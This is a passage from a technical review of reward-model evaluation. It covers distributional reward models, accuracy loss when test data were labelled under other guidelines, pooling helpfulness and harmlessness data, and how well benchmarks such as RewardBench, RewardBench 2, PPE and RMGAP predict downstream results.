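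Language models used as judges have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found that one judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that people disputed and 73.1% of those they agreed on. When people disagreed about whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge chose the compliant response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%.

### Scores with a spread

A single score per response can't represent some kinds of disagreement. Suppose a third response to the egg question is written in rhyme, and half of annotators like it more than any plain answer while the other half like it less. Annotators would then split 50–50 when comparing the rhyme with either a good plain answer or a slightly flawed one, although they all prefer the good plain answer to the flawed one. A Bradley–Terry model would have to give the rhyme the same score as each plain answer, which is impossible if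 the plain answers have different scores.

Distributional reward models predict a range of scores for each response. In the most common version, the range is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If the scores of the two responses are independent, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the standard normal curve. The rhyming answer can now have a middling mean and a very large σ. The two plain answers can have different means and small σs, so the model can predict all three results almost exactly.

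Zhang and colleagues trained a model of this kind on all the annotators' labels, including ties and the difference between slight and significant preferences. They also trained a classifier that predicts how likely a response is to receive each rating from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUC for disputes | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUC for disputes |
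|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The distributional models were no more accurate, which makes sense because a model that describes disagreement better still can't match both sides of it. They were better at finding disputes, but with an AUC of about 0.6 they still raise many false alarms and miss many cases. They may be more useful for choosing pairs for people to check than for removing pairs automatically.

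Zhang and colleagues tried something like this on WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades answers to real users' requests. They used the classifier to find the 50 most divisive prompts and read them. On 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. A developer who had chosen a cautious policy would lose points on all 21.

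*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness in the normal-distribution approach. Multiplying every μ and σ by 10 leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine how large the spreads are. This doesn't affect which of two responses has the larger spread, but it makes the numbers hard to interpret or compare between models.

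Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels for each response, one for whether it clears a low quality bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 2, and a response has an 84% chance of clearing the low one and a 50% chance of clearing the high one. Only a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 fit both probabilities. If the chance of clearing the low bar were 98%, the mean would still be 2, but the standard deviation would be about 1. Fang and colleagues prove that two bars are always enough to determine the mean and standard deviation. They also report better results than earlier methods on four datasets with disputed preferences, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

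The proof assumes that these extra labels reflect the same range of opinion as the comparisons. In the experiments, however, the labels came from another reward model or a language model judge and were reduced to one score per response. Such a score doesn't record how much people disagree about the response, so the predicted spread may partly measure how hard it is to guess the other model's rating. Ratings from several people for each response would fit the theory better but would cost much more to collect.

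## What happens to accuracy when the test data were labelled under other instructions?

Accuracy usually falls, and it can fall far below the 50% expected from guessing if the new instructions reverse the old ones. But reward models also lose accuracy when only the prompts or responses change. Most studies that train on one preference dataset and test on another change the prompts, responses and instructions together, so they can't show how much of the loss comes from the instructions.

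### Helpfulness and harmlessness

In the clearest case, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from all helpfulness data to all red-teaming data in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of data scored far below chance on the other.

A score far below 50% is more informative than one just above it. If a model could not interpret the red-teaming conversations, it would rank the responses roughly at random and get about half the pairs right. To do much worse, it has to rank them by some consistent rule that the new labels reverse, as in the padlock example.

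The rule doesn't have to be about harm, though. According to Le and colleagues, the preferred response is the longer one in 59% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs but only 43% of its harmlessness pairs. A model that always picked the longer response would therefore score about 59% on the first set and 43% on the second without assessing helpfulness or harmlessness. Length alone can't push a score far below chance, but other shallow cues could add to its effect.

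Training on both kinds of data fixed the problem. The larger models' average accuracy levelled off with only a small share of the second kind, while smaller models were more sensitive to the mix. Bai and colleagues also tried giving the harmlessness data ten times its normal weight in training. This lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that the models may first identify the kind of conversation and then score the responses accordingly.

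### Training on one dataset and testing on another

In May 2026, Le and colleagues published a more detailed set of tests using three helpfulness datasets (Anthropic's, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three harmlessness datasets (Anthropic's, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL, which applies several responsible-AI criteria). They trained each model on only one dataset and tested it on all three in the same category.

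They mainly studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one. Researchers use it as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small "teacher" model on half of each training set, with its original labels. The teacher then relabelled the other half, and a "student" with 8 billion parameters learned only from the teacher's labels.

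For comparison, Le and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter models directly on the original labels. These reference models are the most useful ones here because a teacher's mistakes can't have affected them. The results for the Llama versions were:

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic, helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpful | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
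| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic, harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, harmless | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

Among the helpfulness datasets, accuracy falls most when the model trained on HelpSteer3 is tested on Anthropic's data, dropping 18.4 points, from 79.3% to 61.0%. The model trained on Anthropic's own data scores 72.6% there, so about 6.7 points of the fall come from Anthropic's labels being harder to predict, and the other 11.7 from training on a different dataset.

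Comparing scores along a row can also mislead in the other direction. The model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data scores 20 points higher on PKU-SafeRLHF than on its own test set, but this can't mean that it learned PKU-SafeRLHF's guideline better than the one used to label its training data. Comparing scores within a column is fairer because every model in a column is scored on the same test set.

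On average, the reference models scored 5.2 points lower on a new dataset than a model trained on that dataset did. The average gap was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. However, a new source of labels doesn't always lower accuracy. On PKU-SafeRLHF, both models trained on other datasets beat the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, which partly explains the small harmlessness gap. The model trained on RAIL beat it by 7 points with less than a third as many training pairs, and the Qwen versions showed the same pattern. PKU-SafeRLHF's training labels may contain more mistakes than its test labels.

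Small differences in these results mean little, so it is safest to rely on the large gaps. HelpSteer3's test set has only 915 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about three points. The paper also reports a standard deviation across three training runs for every score, and about 40% of those deviations are exactly 0.72 or 0.77, which is odd for independent runs.

### Measuring transfer

To judge the students, Le and colleagues used three measures:

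- The *raw gain* is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the training dataset's own test set.
- The *out-of-distribution gain* is the same difference on a new dataset.
- The *net transfer score* is the out-of-distribution gain minus any amount by which the student falls below the teacher at home.

For example, the standard Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher by 1.7 points on HelpSteer3 test data and by 1.5 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data, so its net transfer score was also 1.5. Another method, SEAM, has the strong model write reasons based on general principles before the weak model picks a label. The SEAM student beat the teacher by 10.0 points on Anthropic's data but fell 15.7 points below it on test data from the dataset it was trained on, for a net score of −5.7.

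These measures compare the student with its teacher, so a student can get a positive score and still perform poorly. The standard student had a net transfer score of 1.5, but its accuracy on Anthropic's data was only 54.4%, not much better than guessing. An older measure divides the student's gain by the reference model's gain, which produces very large scores when the reference model's gain is small. When a reference model beat its teacher by only 0.08 points, a student's gain of 1.23 points became a score of 1,537.5%.

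Le and colleagues suspected that students lose general knowledge as they adapt to one dataset. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the original language model and adds a penalty when the student's internal representation of a response moves too far from the copy's. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR raised accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2% on Anthropic's helpfulness data and from 75.7% to 77.6% on HelpSteer3's own test data. Across all models and datasets, ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons.

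ANCHOR didn't always work. With ANCHOR, the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic's data, below both its teacher and the standard student (59.4% each). Changing the penalty's strength or applying it to a different layer didn't help. For the Llama student trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, ANCHOR lowered accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 68.9% to 66.3%.

The remedy also deals with only a small part of the problem. Learning from a teacher's labels rather than the original ones lowered the standard students' accuracy on new datasets by an average of 1.2 points, and ANCHOR cut this loss to 0.2. It did not recover the other 5.2 points, which the reference models also lost. If the annotators of two datasets had different preferences, preserving a model's general knowledge doesn't give it information about what the second group preferred.

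### Everything changes at once

Instructions alone can't explain the drop in accuracy from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic's data. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens (words or parts of words) and its preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic's data. Several people graded each HelpSteer3 pair, while one crowdworker labelled each Anthropic pair, relying largely on their own idea of what was helpful.

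In most cross-dataset studies, the datasets differ in more than their labelling instructions. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tests reward models for images and text on three datasets that take their prompts from different sources. An AI system labelled one dataset, people made another by correcting models' errors, and the developers of the third inserted false statements into good responses. If a model does well on one and badly on another, the cause could be the prompts, the kind of error or the definition of "better".

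Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, ran a similar test on jokes. They had a language model compare two jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay and dark humor, then fitted a regression that predicts which joke people prefer. Their labels came from Reddit votes, hired raters and visitors to a joke-comparison website called Humor Arena:

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on hired raters | Tested on Humor Arena |
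|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Hired raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

Tikhonov and Ivanov describe the transfer as asymmetric because the Reddit model is close to guessing on other datasets, while the model trained on hired raters' labels does well on Reddit. Most of this asymmetry disappears when models are compared on the same test set. The Reddit model is 12 points behind on the hired raters' labels, compared with the model trained on those labels, and the hired-rater model is 11 points behind the Reddit model on Reddit. For the Reddit and Humor Arena pair, the gaps are 26 and 22 points.

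A difference in taste would produce roughly equal losses in both directions. If two groups disagree on 20% of the same jokes, a perfect model of either group would get 80% on the other's labels. But the jokes also differed, since Humor Arena used jokes written by language models. A simpler version of the method scored only 45% on Humor Arena after training on that dataset's own labels, so gaps of a few points are probably not meaningful.

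### Pooling opposed preferences

Anthropic's mixture experiment suggests that one model can learn two opposed sets of preferences. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, tested this with five datasets. These were Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, OpenAI's summaries, conversations from the OpenAssistant project, and WebGPT, which contains answers researched on the web. They trained a separate reward model on each dataset and one model on all five, using about 40,000 pairs from each dataset. They also tried averaging the scores of the five separate models. The table shows the results for the two datasets with the most obvious conflict:

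| Base model | Test data | Separate model for that dataset | One model for all five | Average of five models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Helpful | 67.8% | 65.0% | 55.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Harmless | 69.1% | 64.6% | 51.8% |
| LLaMa2-7B | Helpful | 73.1% | 72.1% | 61.9% |
| LLaMa2-7B | Harmless | 74.8% | 72.7% | 54.2% |
| LLaMa2-13B | Helpful | 75.3% | 73.9% | 56.0% |
| LLaMa2-13B | Harmless | 74.8% | 73.9% | 49.4% |

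Pooling datasets lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 2.8 points on helpfulness and 4.5 on harmlessness, but lowered the largest model's by only 1.4 and 0.9. Pooling can also raise accuracy when the datasets don't conflict much. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WebGPT rose from 67.1% to 72.0%. Bai and colleagues similarly found that large models could learn from both summaries and helpful and harmless conversations without losing accuracy on either.

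Averaging the scores of separate models worked badly, which Zeng and colleagues take as a sign that the models' preferences conflict. This is probably part of the explanation, but reward models also use different scales. If one model's scores for two responses typically differ by 5 points and another's by 0.5, the first model will nearly always determine which response has the higher average, even if it predicts that dataset's labels poorly.

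Pooling worsened calibration, which accuracy doesn't measure. Zeng and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For the 7-billion-parameter models, it rose from 0.033 with separate training to 0.057 with pooling, even though average accuracy was slightly higher. They reduced it to 0.046, with little change in average accuracy, by adjusting each dataset's weight during training so that the datasets pulled the model in conflicting directions less.

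A pooled model can follow both guidelines only if something in the text indicates which one applies. Anthropic's data contain many such clues, since a request for help with an essay looks nothing like an attempt to provoke insults. Without them, the result from Pukdee and colleagues described earlier implies that training moves the model toward the overall share of labels each response gets.

Suppose both guidelines cover the padlock request. Under the first, 90% of annotators prefer the full answer to the refusal, but only 20% do under the second. A model trained on equal numbers of labels from each would rank the full answer first, because 55% of the labels favour it. Its ranking would then match 90% of the labels under the first guideline and 20% under the second. If the second guideline supplied twice as many labels, only 43% would favour the full answer and the model would rank the refusal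 first, even if the developers of the larger dataset never intended its size to decide the ranking.

### Changing only the prompts or responses

Reward models can lose a lot of accuracy even when the guideline stays the same. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, translated OpenAI's summary comparisons from English into French, Spanish and German and kept the original labels. These are the average accuracies of one English-trained reward model:

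| What they translated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% |
| The prompts | 70.3% |
| The responses | 65.7% |
| Both | 64.4% |

Translating both lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, although the definition of a good summary hadn't changed. The drop might be slightly smaller with perfect translations, because a clumsy translation can make the better summary worse. Still, the 7.9-point drop isn't much smaller than the 11.7 points that the HelpSteer3 model lost from training on different data, so a loss of that size is weak evidence that the guidelines conflict.

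Changes to the responses lowered accuracy more than changes to the prompts did. In another test, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words, and even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they had expected. The model's scores apparently depended largely on the summary itself rather than on how well it matched the original post. The model was fairly small, so the prompt may have more effect on the scores of larger models.

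In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) changed the prompts and responses in more natural ways. To change the prompts, they trained models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles that the same people had labelled. To change the responses, they took held-out prompts from UltraFeedback, generated new answers with two versions of Llama-3-8B, and had GPT-4 label them using UltraFeedback's original procedure.

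Direct preference optimization produces an implicit reward model, which has no separate scoring layer. Its score reflects how much more likely the language model has become to write a response since training began. These implicit models did worse than ordinary reward models after both kinds of change. The labelling procedure stayed the same, so conflicting guidelines are a poor explanation for the difference.

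Lin and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on UltraFeedback, LMArena data or Anthropic's data and tested each on five other datasets. The two kinds did equally well on held-out data from the training dataset, with the ordinary model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the ordinary model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, by an average of about 3 points.

Accuracy can also fall because the responses get better. Bai and colleagues collected data in three stages, using better language models each time, and trained a reward model on all the data. The model scored 74% on test pairs from the first stage, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. They conclude that good responses are harder to tell apart. The type of task also changed, with red-teaming making up almost half of the first stage and none of the third, but closer comparisons plausibly explain much of the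 fall.

### When accuracy stays on the line

A fall in accuracy matters less if it affects all models predictably, because a developer can still use familiar data to choose the best one. This makes accuracy on the line useful in practice. In one test, Miller and colleagues trained 949 models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested them on CINIC-10, which has the same categories but takes its photographs from another source. After they rescaled the axes, a straight line explained 99.1% of the variation in the models' CINIC-10 scores.

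The pattern can fail even when the labels keep the same meaning. For the tissue slides, models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals were between about 50% and 95% accurate on slides from a new one. Preference data add another problem, because a change in the guidelines can reverse which response is labelled as better.

Suppose two guidelines give opposite labels on a share f of the same pairs, and a model matches the first guideline with probability s, whether or not the guidelines agree on the pair. Under the second guideline, the model is right on the pairs where the guidelines agree and it matched the first, which make up (1 − f)s of the total. It is also right on the contested pairs where it failed to match the first, which make up f(1 − s). Its accuracy under the second guideline is therefore

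(1 − f)s + f(1 − s) = f + s(1 − 2f)

Here is what this means when the guidelines disagree on 20% or 60% of pairs:

| Accuracy under the first guideline | Under the second, 20% contested | Under the second, 60% contested |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 62% | 46% |
| 80% | 68% | 44% |
| 90% | 74% | 42% |
| 100% | 80% | 40% |

With 20% contested, the line is flatter but still rises. A model that gains 10 points under the first guideline gains 6 under the second, so the better model stays ahead. With 60% contested, the line falls, and a 10-point gain under the first guideline lowers accuracy under the second by 2 points. With exactly 50% contested, every model scores 50% under the second guideline.

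Random mistakes that reverse 20% of the test labels would produce the same numbers, so a flatter line doesn't prove that the guidelines differ. Random mistakes are less likely to explain a falling line, because they would have to reverse more than half the labels. If the formula's assumptions held for Anthropic's red-teaming data, a helpfulness model could score below 50% there only if the two guidelines disagreed on most of the pairs.

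Noise in the training labels can also make accuracy on new data fall as accuracy on familiar data rises, even if the meaning of the labels never changes. *Accuracy on the wrong line* reports an experiment with more than 400 models that classify satellite images. The researchers made the training labels noisy and created a misleading link between the region in an image and its label. Among models that had memorized the noisy labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on new data. The two accuracies rose together when the labels were clean and, less closely, when the researchers stopped training before the models had memorized the noise.

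This happens because a model can't memorize a wrong label using features that point to the right one, so it relies on irrelevant details that may change in new data. More training data didn't solve this in the paper's simulations, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize. Preference labels are noisy too, but Bai, Lin, Zeng and their colleagues trained their reward models on each pair only once. That gives the models less opportunity to memorize labels, so the problem is probably milder for reward models trained this way.

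The formula also assumes that each model is equally accurate on contested and uncontested pairs. Real models may not be, and then the ranking can reverse even if the guidelines usually agree. Suppose again that they disagree on 20% of pairs. Measured against the first guideline, model X is right on 90% of the shared pairs and 50% of the contested ones, while model Y is right on 85% and 90%:

| | Accuracy under the first guideline | Accuracy under the second guideline |
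|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% |
| Model Y | 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 90% = 86% | 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 10% = 70% |

Model Y scores 4 points higher than Model X under the first guideline and 12 points lower under the second. Y has learned how the first guideline labels the contested pairs, perhaps by learning to prefer responses that answer risky requests, while X performs at chance on those pairs. X is more accurate on the pairs that both guidelines label the same way, but a developer who tested only under the first guideline would choose Y.

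In general, the ranking reverses when the models' difference on contested pairs, multiplied by the share of contested pairs, is larger than their difference on shared pairs, multiplied by the share of shared pairs. In this example, the contested pairs contribute 0.2 × 40 = 8 points and the shared pairs 0.8 × 5 = 4 points. Accuracy is therefore most likely to stay on the line when models differ mainly in general skill, and least likely when developers have tuned some of them closely to one guideline.

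Of the six Qwen models that learned from HelpSteer3 in Le and colleagues' results, the reference model was the most accurate on HelpSteer3, with 79.2%, but only the fourth most accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with 58.4%. The SEAM student was the least accurate on HelpSteer3, with 64.2%, and the most accurate on Anthropic's data, with 67.6%. SEAM's labels drew on the strong model's own principles, so this student may have learned less of what is peculiar to HelpSteer3. This evidence is only suggestive, because the other five models show no clear trend and the prompts and responses changed along with the guideline.

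## Do different benchmarks rank reward models in the same order?

Benchmarks that determine the right answer in similar ways often rank reward models in the same order. RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2, ranked 14 reward models from one research group almost identically, but a test built from people's votes ranked the same models quite differently. None of these rankings reliably predicts which reward model will produce the best language model when used in training.

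### How benchmarks decide which response is right

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark half of which consists of 16,038 votes by 6,120 LMArena users. Each pair of responses has only one vote, so a single unusual opinion can decide a label.

The other half of PPE tests whether reward models prefer correct answers. Language models answered 2,555 questions 32 times each, and a program checked the answers, for example by running the code. All the mistakes occurred naturally.

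RewardBench and RewardBench 2 often use deliberately planted errors. RewardBench pairs working code with a version that contains a bug. For some of RewardBench 2's factual questions, Malik and colleagues told language models to add subtle errors to their answers. They found that reward models caught these planted errors more easily than natural ones, so a benchmark with many planted errors can make reward models look better than they are.

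Some benchmarks also use language models as judges. RewardBench's chat section includes pairs in which GPT-4 had rated one response high and the other low, and people then checked the pairs. RewardBench 2 kept factual questions only if GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on the most accurate answer, which removed about 30% of the examples.

Finally, developers can write a rubric for labeling. GPT-4o used one to label RewardBench 2's safety questions, and people checked every example. The researchers left out several types of request on which people disagree about what a model should do. This makes the labels easier to defend, but a high safety score is weak evidence of how a reward model judges the disputed cases.

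### One model, two very different scores

The original RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four sections: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The 2024 leaderboard added a fifth section, Prior Sets, made up of older test sets: Anthropic's helpfulness data, a smaller Anthropic set on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Reddit votes from SHP, and OpenAI's summary comparisons. Lambert and colleagues gave this section half the weight of the others, citing noise and a lack of clearly defined tasks.

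Including the older datasets, called Prior Sets, in the overall score affected the ranking. Tulu 2 DPO 70B, a chat model, scored 76.1% overall but only 52.8% on Prior Sets. An ordinary reward model built on the much smaller Mistral 7B scored 76.9% overall and 74.3% on Prior Sets. Without Prior Sets, Tulu would have been ahead by 79.0% to 77.3%.

Tulu probably scored low on the older sets partly because they follow different guidelines, or none at all in the case of SHP, where Tulu scored 45.4%. But guidelines can't explain most of the gap. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, scored 73.6% on the same sets, so a model can predict many of these labels from a general idea of a good response.

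UltraRM-13b and PairRM were also trained on data from the same sources as the older sets, and their averages on those sets work out at 72.9% and 69.6%. Starling-RM-34B was not, yet it scored 71.4%. Training on such data may help on individual sets (UltraRM beat Starling by about 9 points on SHP), but a model can do far better than Tulu without it.

The use of implicit scores for DPO models, described in the previous section, fits the pattern best. Among the 20 best open models in 2024, every DPO model scored between 48% and 56% on Prior Sets, while every other model with a result there scored between 70% and 76%. The same split appears in the Eurus family, where the ordinary reward model averaged 71.7% and a chat model with this kind of implicit score averaged 52.6%.

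The scoring method can't be the only cause, because Tulu scored 97.5% on RewardBench's chat section with the same method. A plausible explanation is that implicit scores become unreliable on text unlike the model's training data, such as Reddit comments and one-paragraph summaries. Implicit scores are also fragile, since accuracy on the other four sections fell by 4.5 to 18 points when Lambert and colleagues left out the original model that the score uses for comparison.

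### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

ArmoRM-Llama3-8B had the highest score in the 2024 RewardBench paper, at 89.0%. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that it had fallen to 24th on the leaderboard by September 2025. Top scores have since passed 95%, which makes the best models hard to tell apart.

Some of RewardBench's labels also correlate with features unrelated to quality. In the math pairs, the right answer is a reference solution written by a person, and the wrong one comes from a language model. Three reward models got only 4% to 11% of these pairs right. A model that couldn't do math would get about half right, so these models were probably reacting to something else that separates the two kinds of answer, such as length or style. A model with the opposite bias could get nearly all of them right.

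The labels may still be correct. Lambert and colleagues kept only math pairs in which the language model made an error, so that no pair would contain two correct answers.

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it. Part of the drop comes from the format, which requires the reward model to score one right response above three wrong ones. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting each of the three comparisons right would pick the right response only 86% of the time. Also, about 70% of the prompts are unpublished requests from real users, so developers are less likely to have trained on them.

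The best model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1%. Its accuracy ranged from 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers to 66.3% at checking whether answers followed precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

Researchers still use other benchmarks alongside RewardBench 2 or instead of it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) used it with PPE, RMB and RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model's scores respond to small differences in content and not to style. *CDRRM* (2026) used the original RewardBench with RM-Bench and RMB.

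### How closely the orders match

Malik and colleagues published scores for 17 of their own reward models on several benchmarks, along with the results of using each one in practice. They deliberately made three of these models bad by reversing their training labels. The table shows Spearman rank correlations calculated from the scores of the other 14. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

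| Benchmark | Correlation with RewardBench 2 | With best-of-16 results | With reinforcement-learning results |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.93 | 0.56 | −0.78 |
| RewardBench 2 | – | 0.67 | −0.72 |
| PPE, correct answers | 0.83 | 0.74 | −0.61 |
| RM-Bench | 0.78 | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.38 | 0.86 | −0.22 |

The four benchmarks that reward a verified answer rank the models in similar orders. The human votes rank them differently, as we would expect if voters care about more than correctness. However, the 14 models' accuracy on the votes ranged only from 59.5% to 63.5%, so some of that order may be due to chance. With 14 models, any correlation between about −0.54 and 0.54 is also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

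Benchmark rankings probably agree less closely when the models come from different developers. Malik and colleagues found a weaker relation between scores on the two versions of RewardBench for outside models than for their own, and suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the first version. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM clearly reverse order between RewardBench and PPE. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was 6th on RewardBench in September 2025, 18 places above ArmoRM, but on the part of PPE that tests for correct answers, it scored 56% and ArmoRM scored 61%.

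More recent results for small judge models also show rankings that only partly agree. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports results on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 for several setups that pair a judge with a model that writes its grading criteria. For five of them, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks works out at 0.7. The top two setups were the same on both benchmarks, but the one in third place on RewardBench 2 came last on RewardBench.

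For judges like these, the rules for ties can also change the ranking. *Open Rubric System* (2026) shows its judge each pair of responses in both orders and records a tie if the verdict changes. RewardBench 2 gives partial credit when a judge rates several responses equally, while other benchmarks count a tie as a loss.

### Do higher scores lead to better language models?

In the table, every benchmark's ranking is negatively correlated with the results of reinforcement learning. This doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because five of the 14 reward models were a poor match for the language model being trained. They came from a different model family or had learned from different prompts. These five ranked among the top seven on RewardBench 2 but produced the five worst language models.

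Language models trained with the other nine all scored about 60% on a set of standard tests, although the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 50% to 69%. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.6%, raised the language model's score only from 54.1% to 54.5%, while a well-matched one that scored 49.8% raised it to 60.2%.

RewardBench 2 is a better guide to best-of-N sampling. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results. But those models varied widely in quality, and separating good models from bad ones is easier than ranking the good ones. Among the 14 models above, the rank correlation was 0.67.

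Frick and colleagues had already found that, among nine leading reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse language models. They used each reward model to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, then collected 12,190 blind votes on the resulting models from LMArena users. Four of the nine copies ended up slightly below the original model, although the differences were within the margin of error.

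PPE's best measures had a correlation of 0.77 with the same votes. This is encouraging but probably too high. With nine models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and PPE selected the strongest measures from many. Users of the same website also supplied both the benchmark's votes and the votes it was compared with, so both sets reflect a similar idea of what "better" means.

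Testing whether a benchmark predicts later results requires a way to judge those results. Malik and colleagues mostly used tests of knowledge, math, code and instruction following. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are, and acknowledges that this doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate. A benchmark can predict one of these outcomes well and another badly.

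### Changing the preference on purpose

Most benchmarks rank the responses to each prompt in one fixed order. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) instead varies the prompt so that the right response changes. Language models first answered each of 1,097 requests in four styles, which varied in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. Another model then wrote a new prompt to suit each answer. In one prompt about armed robbery, the user is drafting legal documents and needs a precise definition. In another, the user is preparing a safety workshop for teenagers and needs a relaxed explanation with examples.

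Under this design, a reward model that ignores the prompt and always prefers the same style gets exactly 50% of pairs right and picks the best of four responses exactly 25% of the time. Higher scores show some ability to adapt to the prompt.

| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Same ranking for reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four responses | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
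| Qwen2.5-7B, rating each from 1 to 10 | 43.8% | 20.0% | not listed by name |
| Tulu 3 8B, ordinary reward model | 62.7% | 39.3% | not listed by name |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% | not listed by name |

The best of 24 setups picked the right response only 49.27% of the time. The two leaders, the large Qwen judge and the small Skywork model, are effectively tied, but the Qwen judge usually changed its ranking when the prompt was reworded, so a developer has good reason to prefer the Skywork model. The DPO version of Tulu 3 again scored well below the ordinary reward model with the same starting point. Qwen2.5-7B's score below 50% is less notable than it seems, because RMGAP counts equal ratings as losses.

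It is harder to say how much better a model could do, because Zhou and Li don't report how often people pick the intended response. They checked a fifth of the examples by hand, but language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the filtering. If two of the four explanations would suit a teenager's workshop, part of the 51-point gap to a perfect score reflects taste.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured an upper limit on accuracy. It used 2,830 questions from different users, each with a rubric describing what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the rubric and one that avoided it. The same model, when shown the rubric, chose the correct response 97.8% to 99.1% of the time, depending on the topic. Without the rubric, the best result on any topic was 75.94%, also from Gemini 3 Flash.

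Ma and colleagues attribute this gap to a failure to infer what individual users want, but in the main test the reward models were given only the question and the responses, and no model could reliably infer a personal preference from those. General reward models did worse when the user's past questions were added, which is better evidence of a weakness.

The models may have beaten 50% partly because the preferred responses were also better in general. Human raters gave those responses about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the others. Style may also have helped, since a simple classifier that saw only how often each response used words like "the" and "of" picked the preferred response up to 65% of the time.

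The paper's claim that its benchmark is a faithful predictor of later results is too strong. The rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Both were higher than those of two earlier personalized benchmarks, but with only six reward models, neither can be distinguished from zero. The reward model with the lowest accuracy produced the second-best results in both settings.

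### What a gap between two scores means

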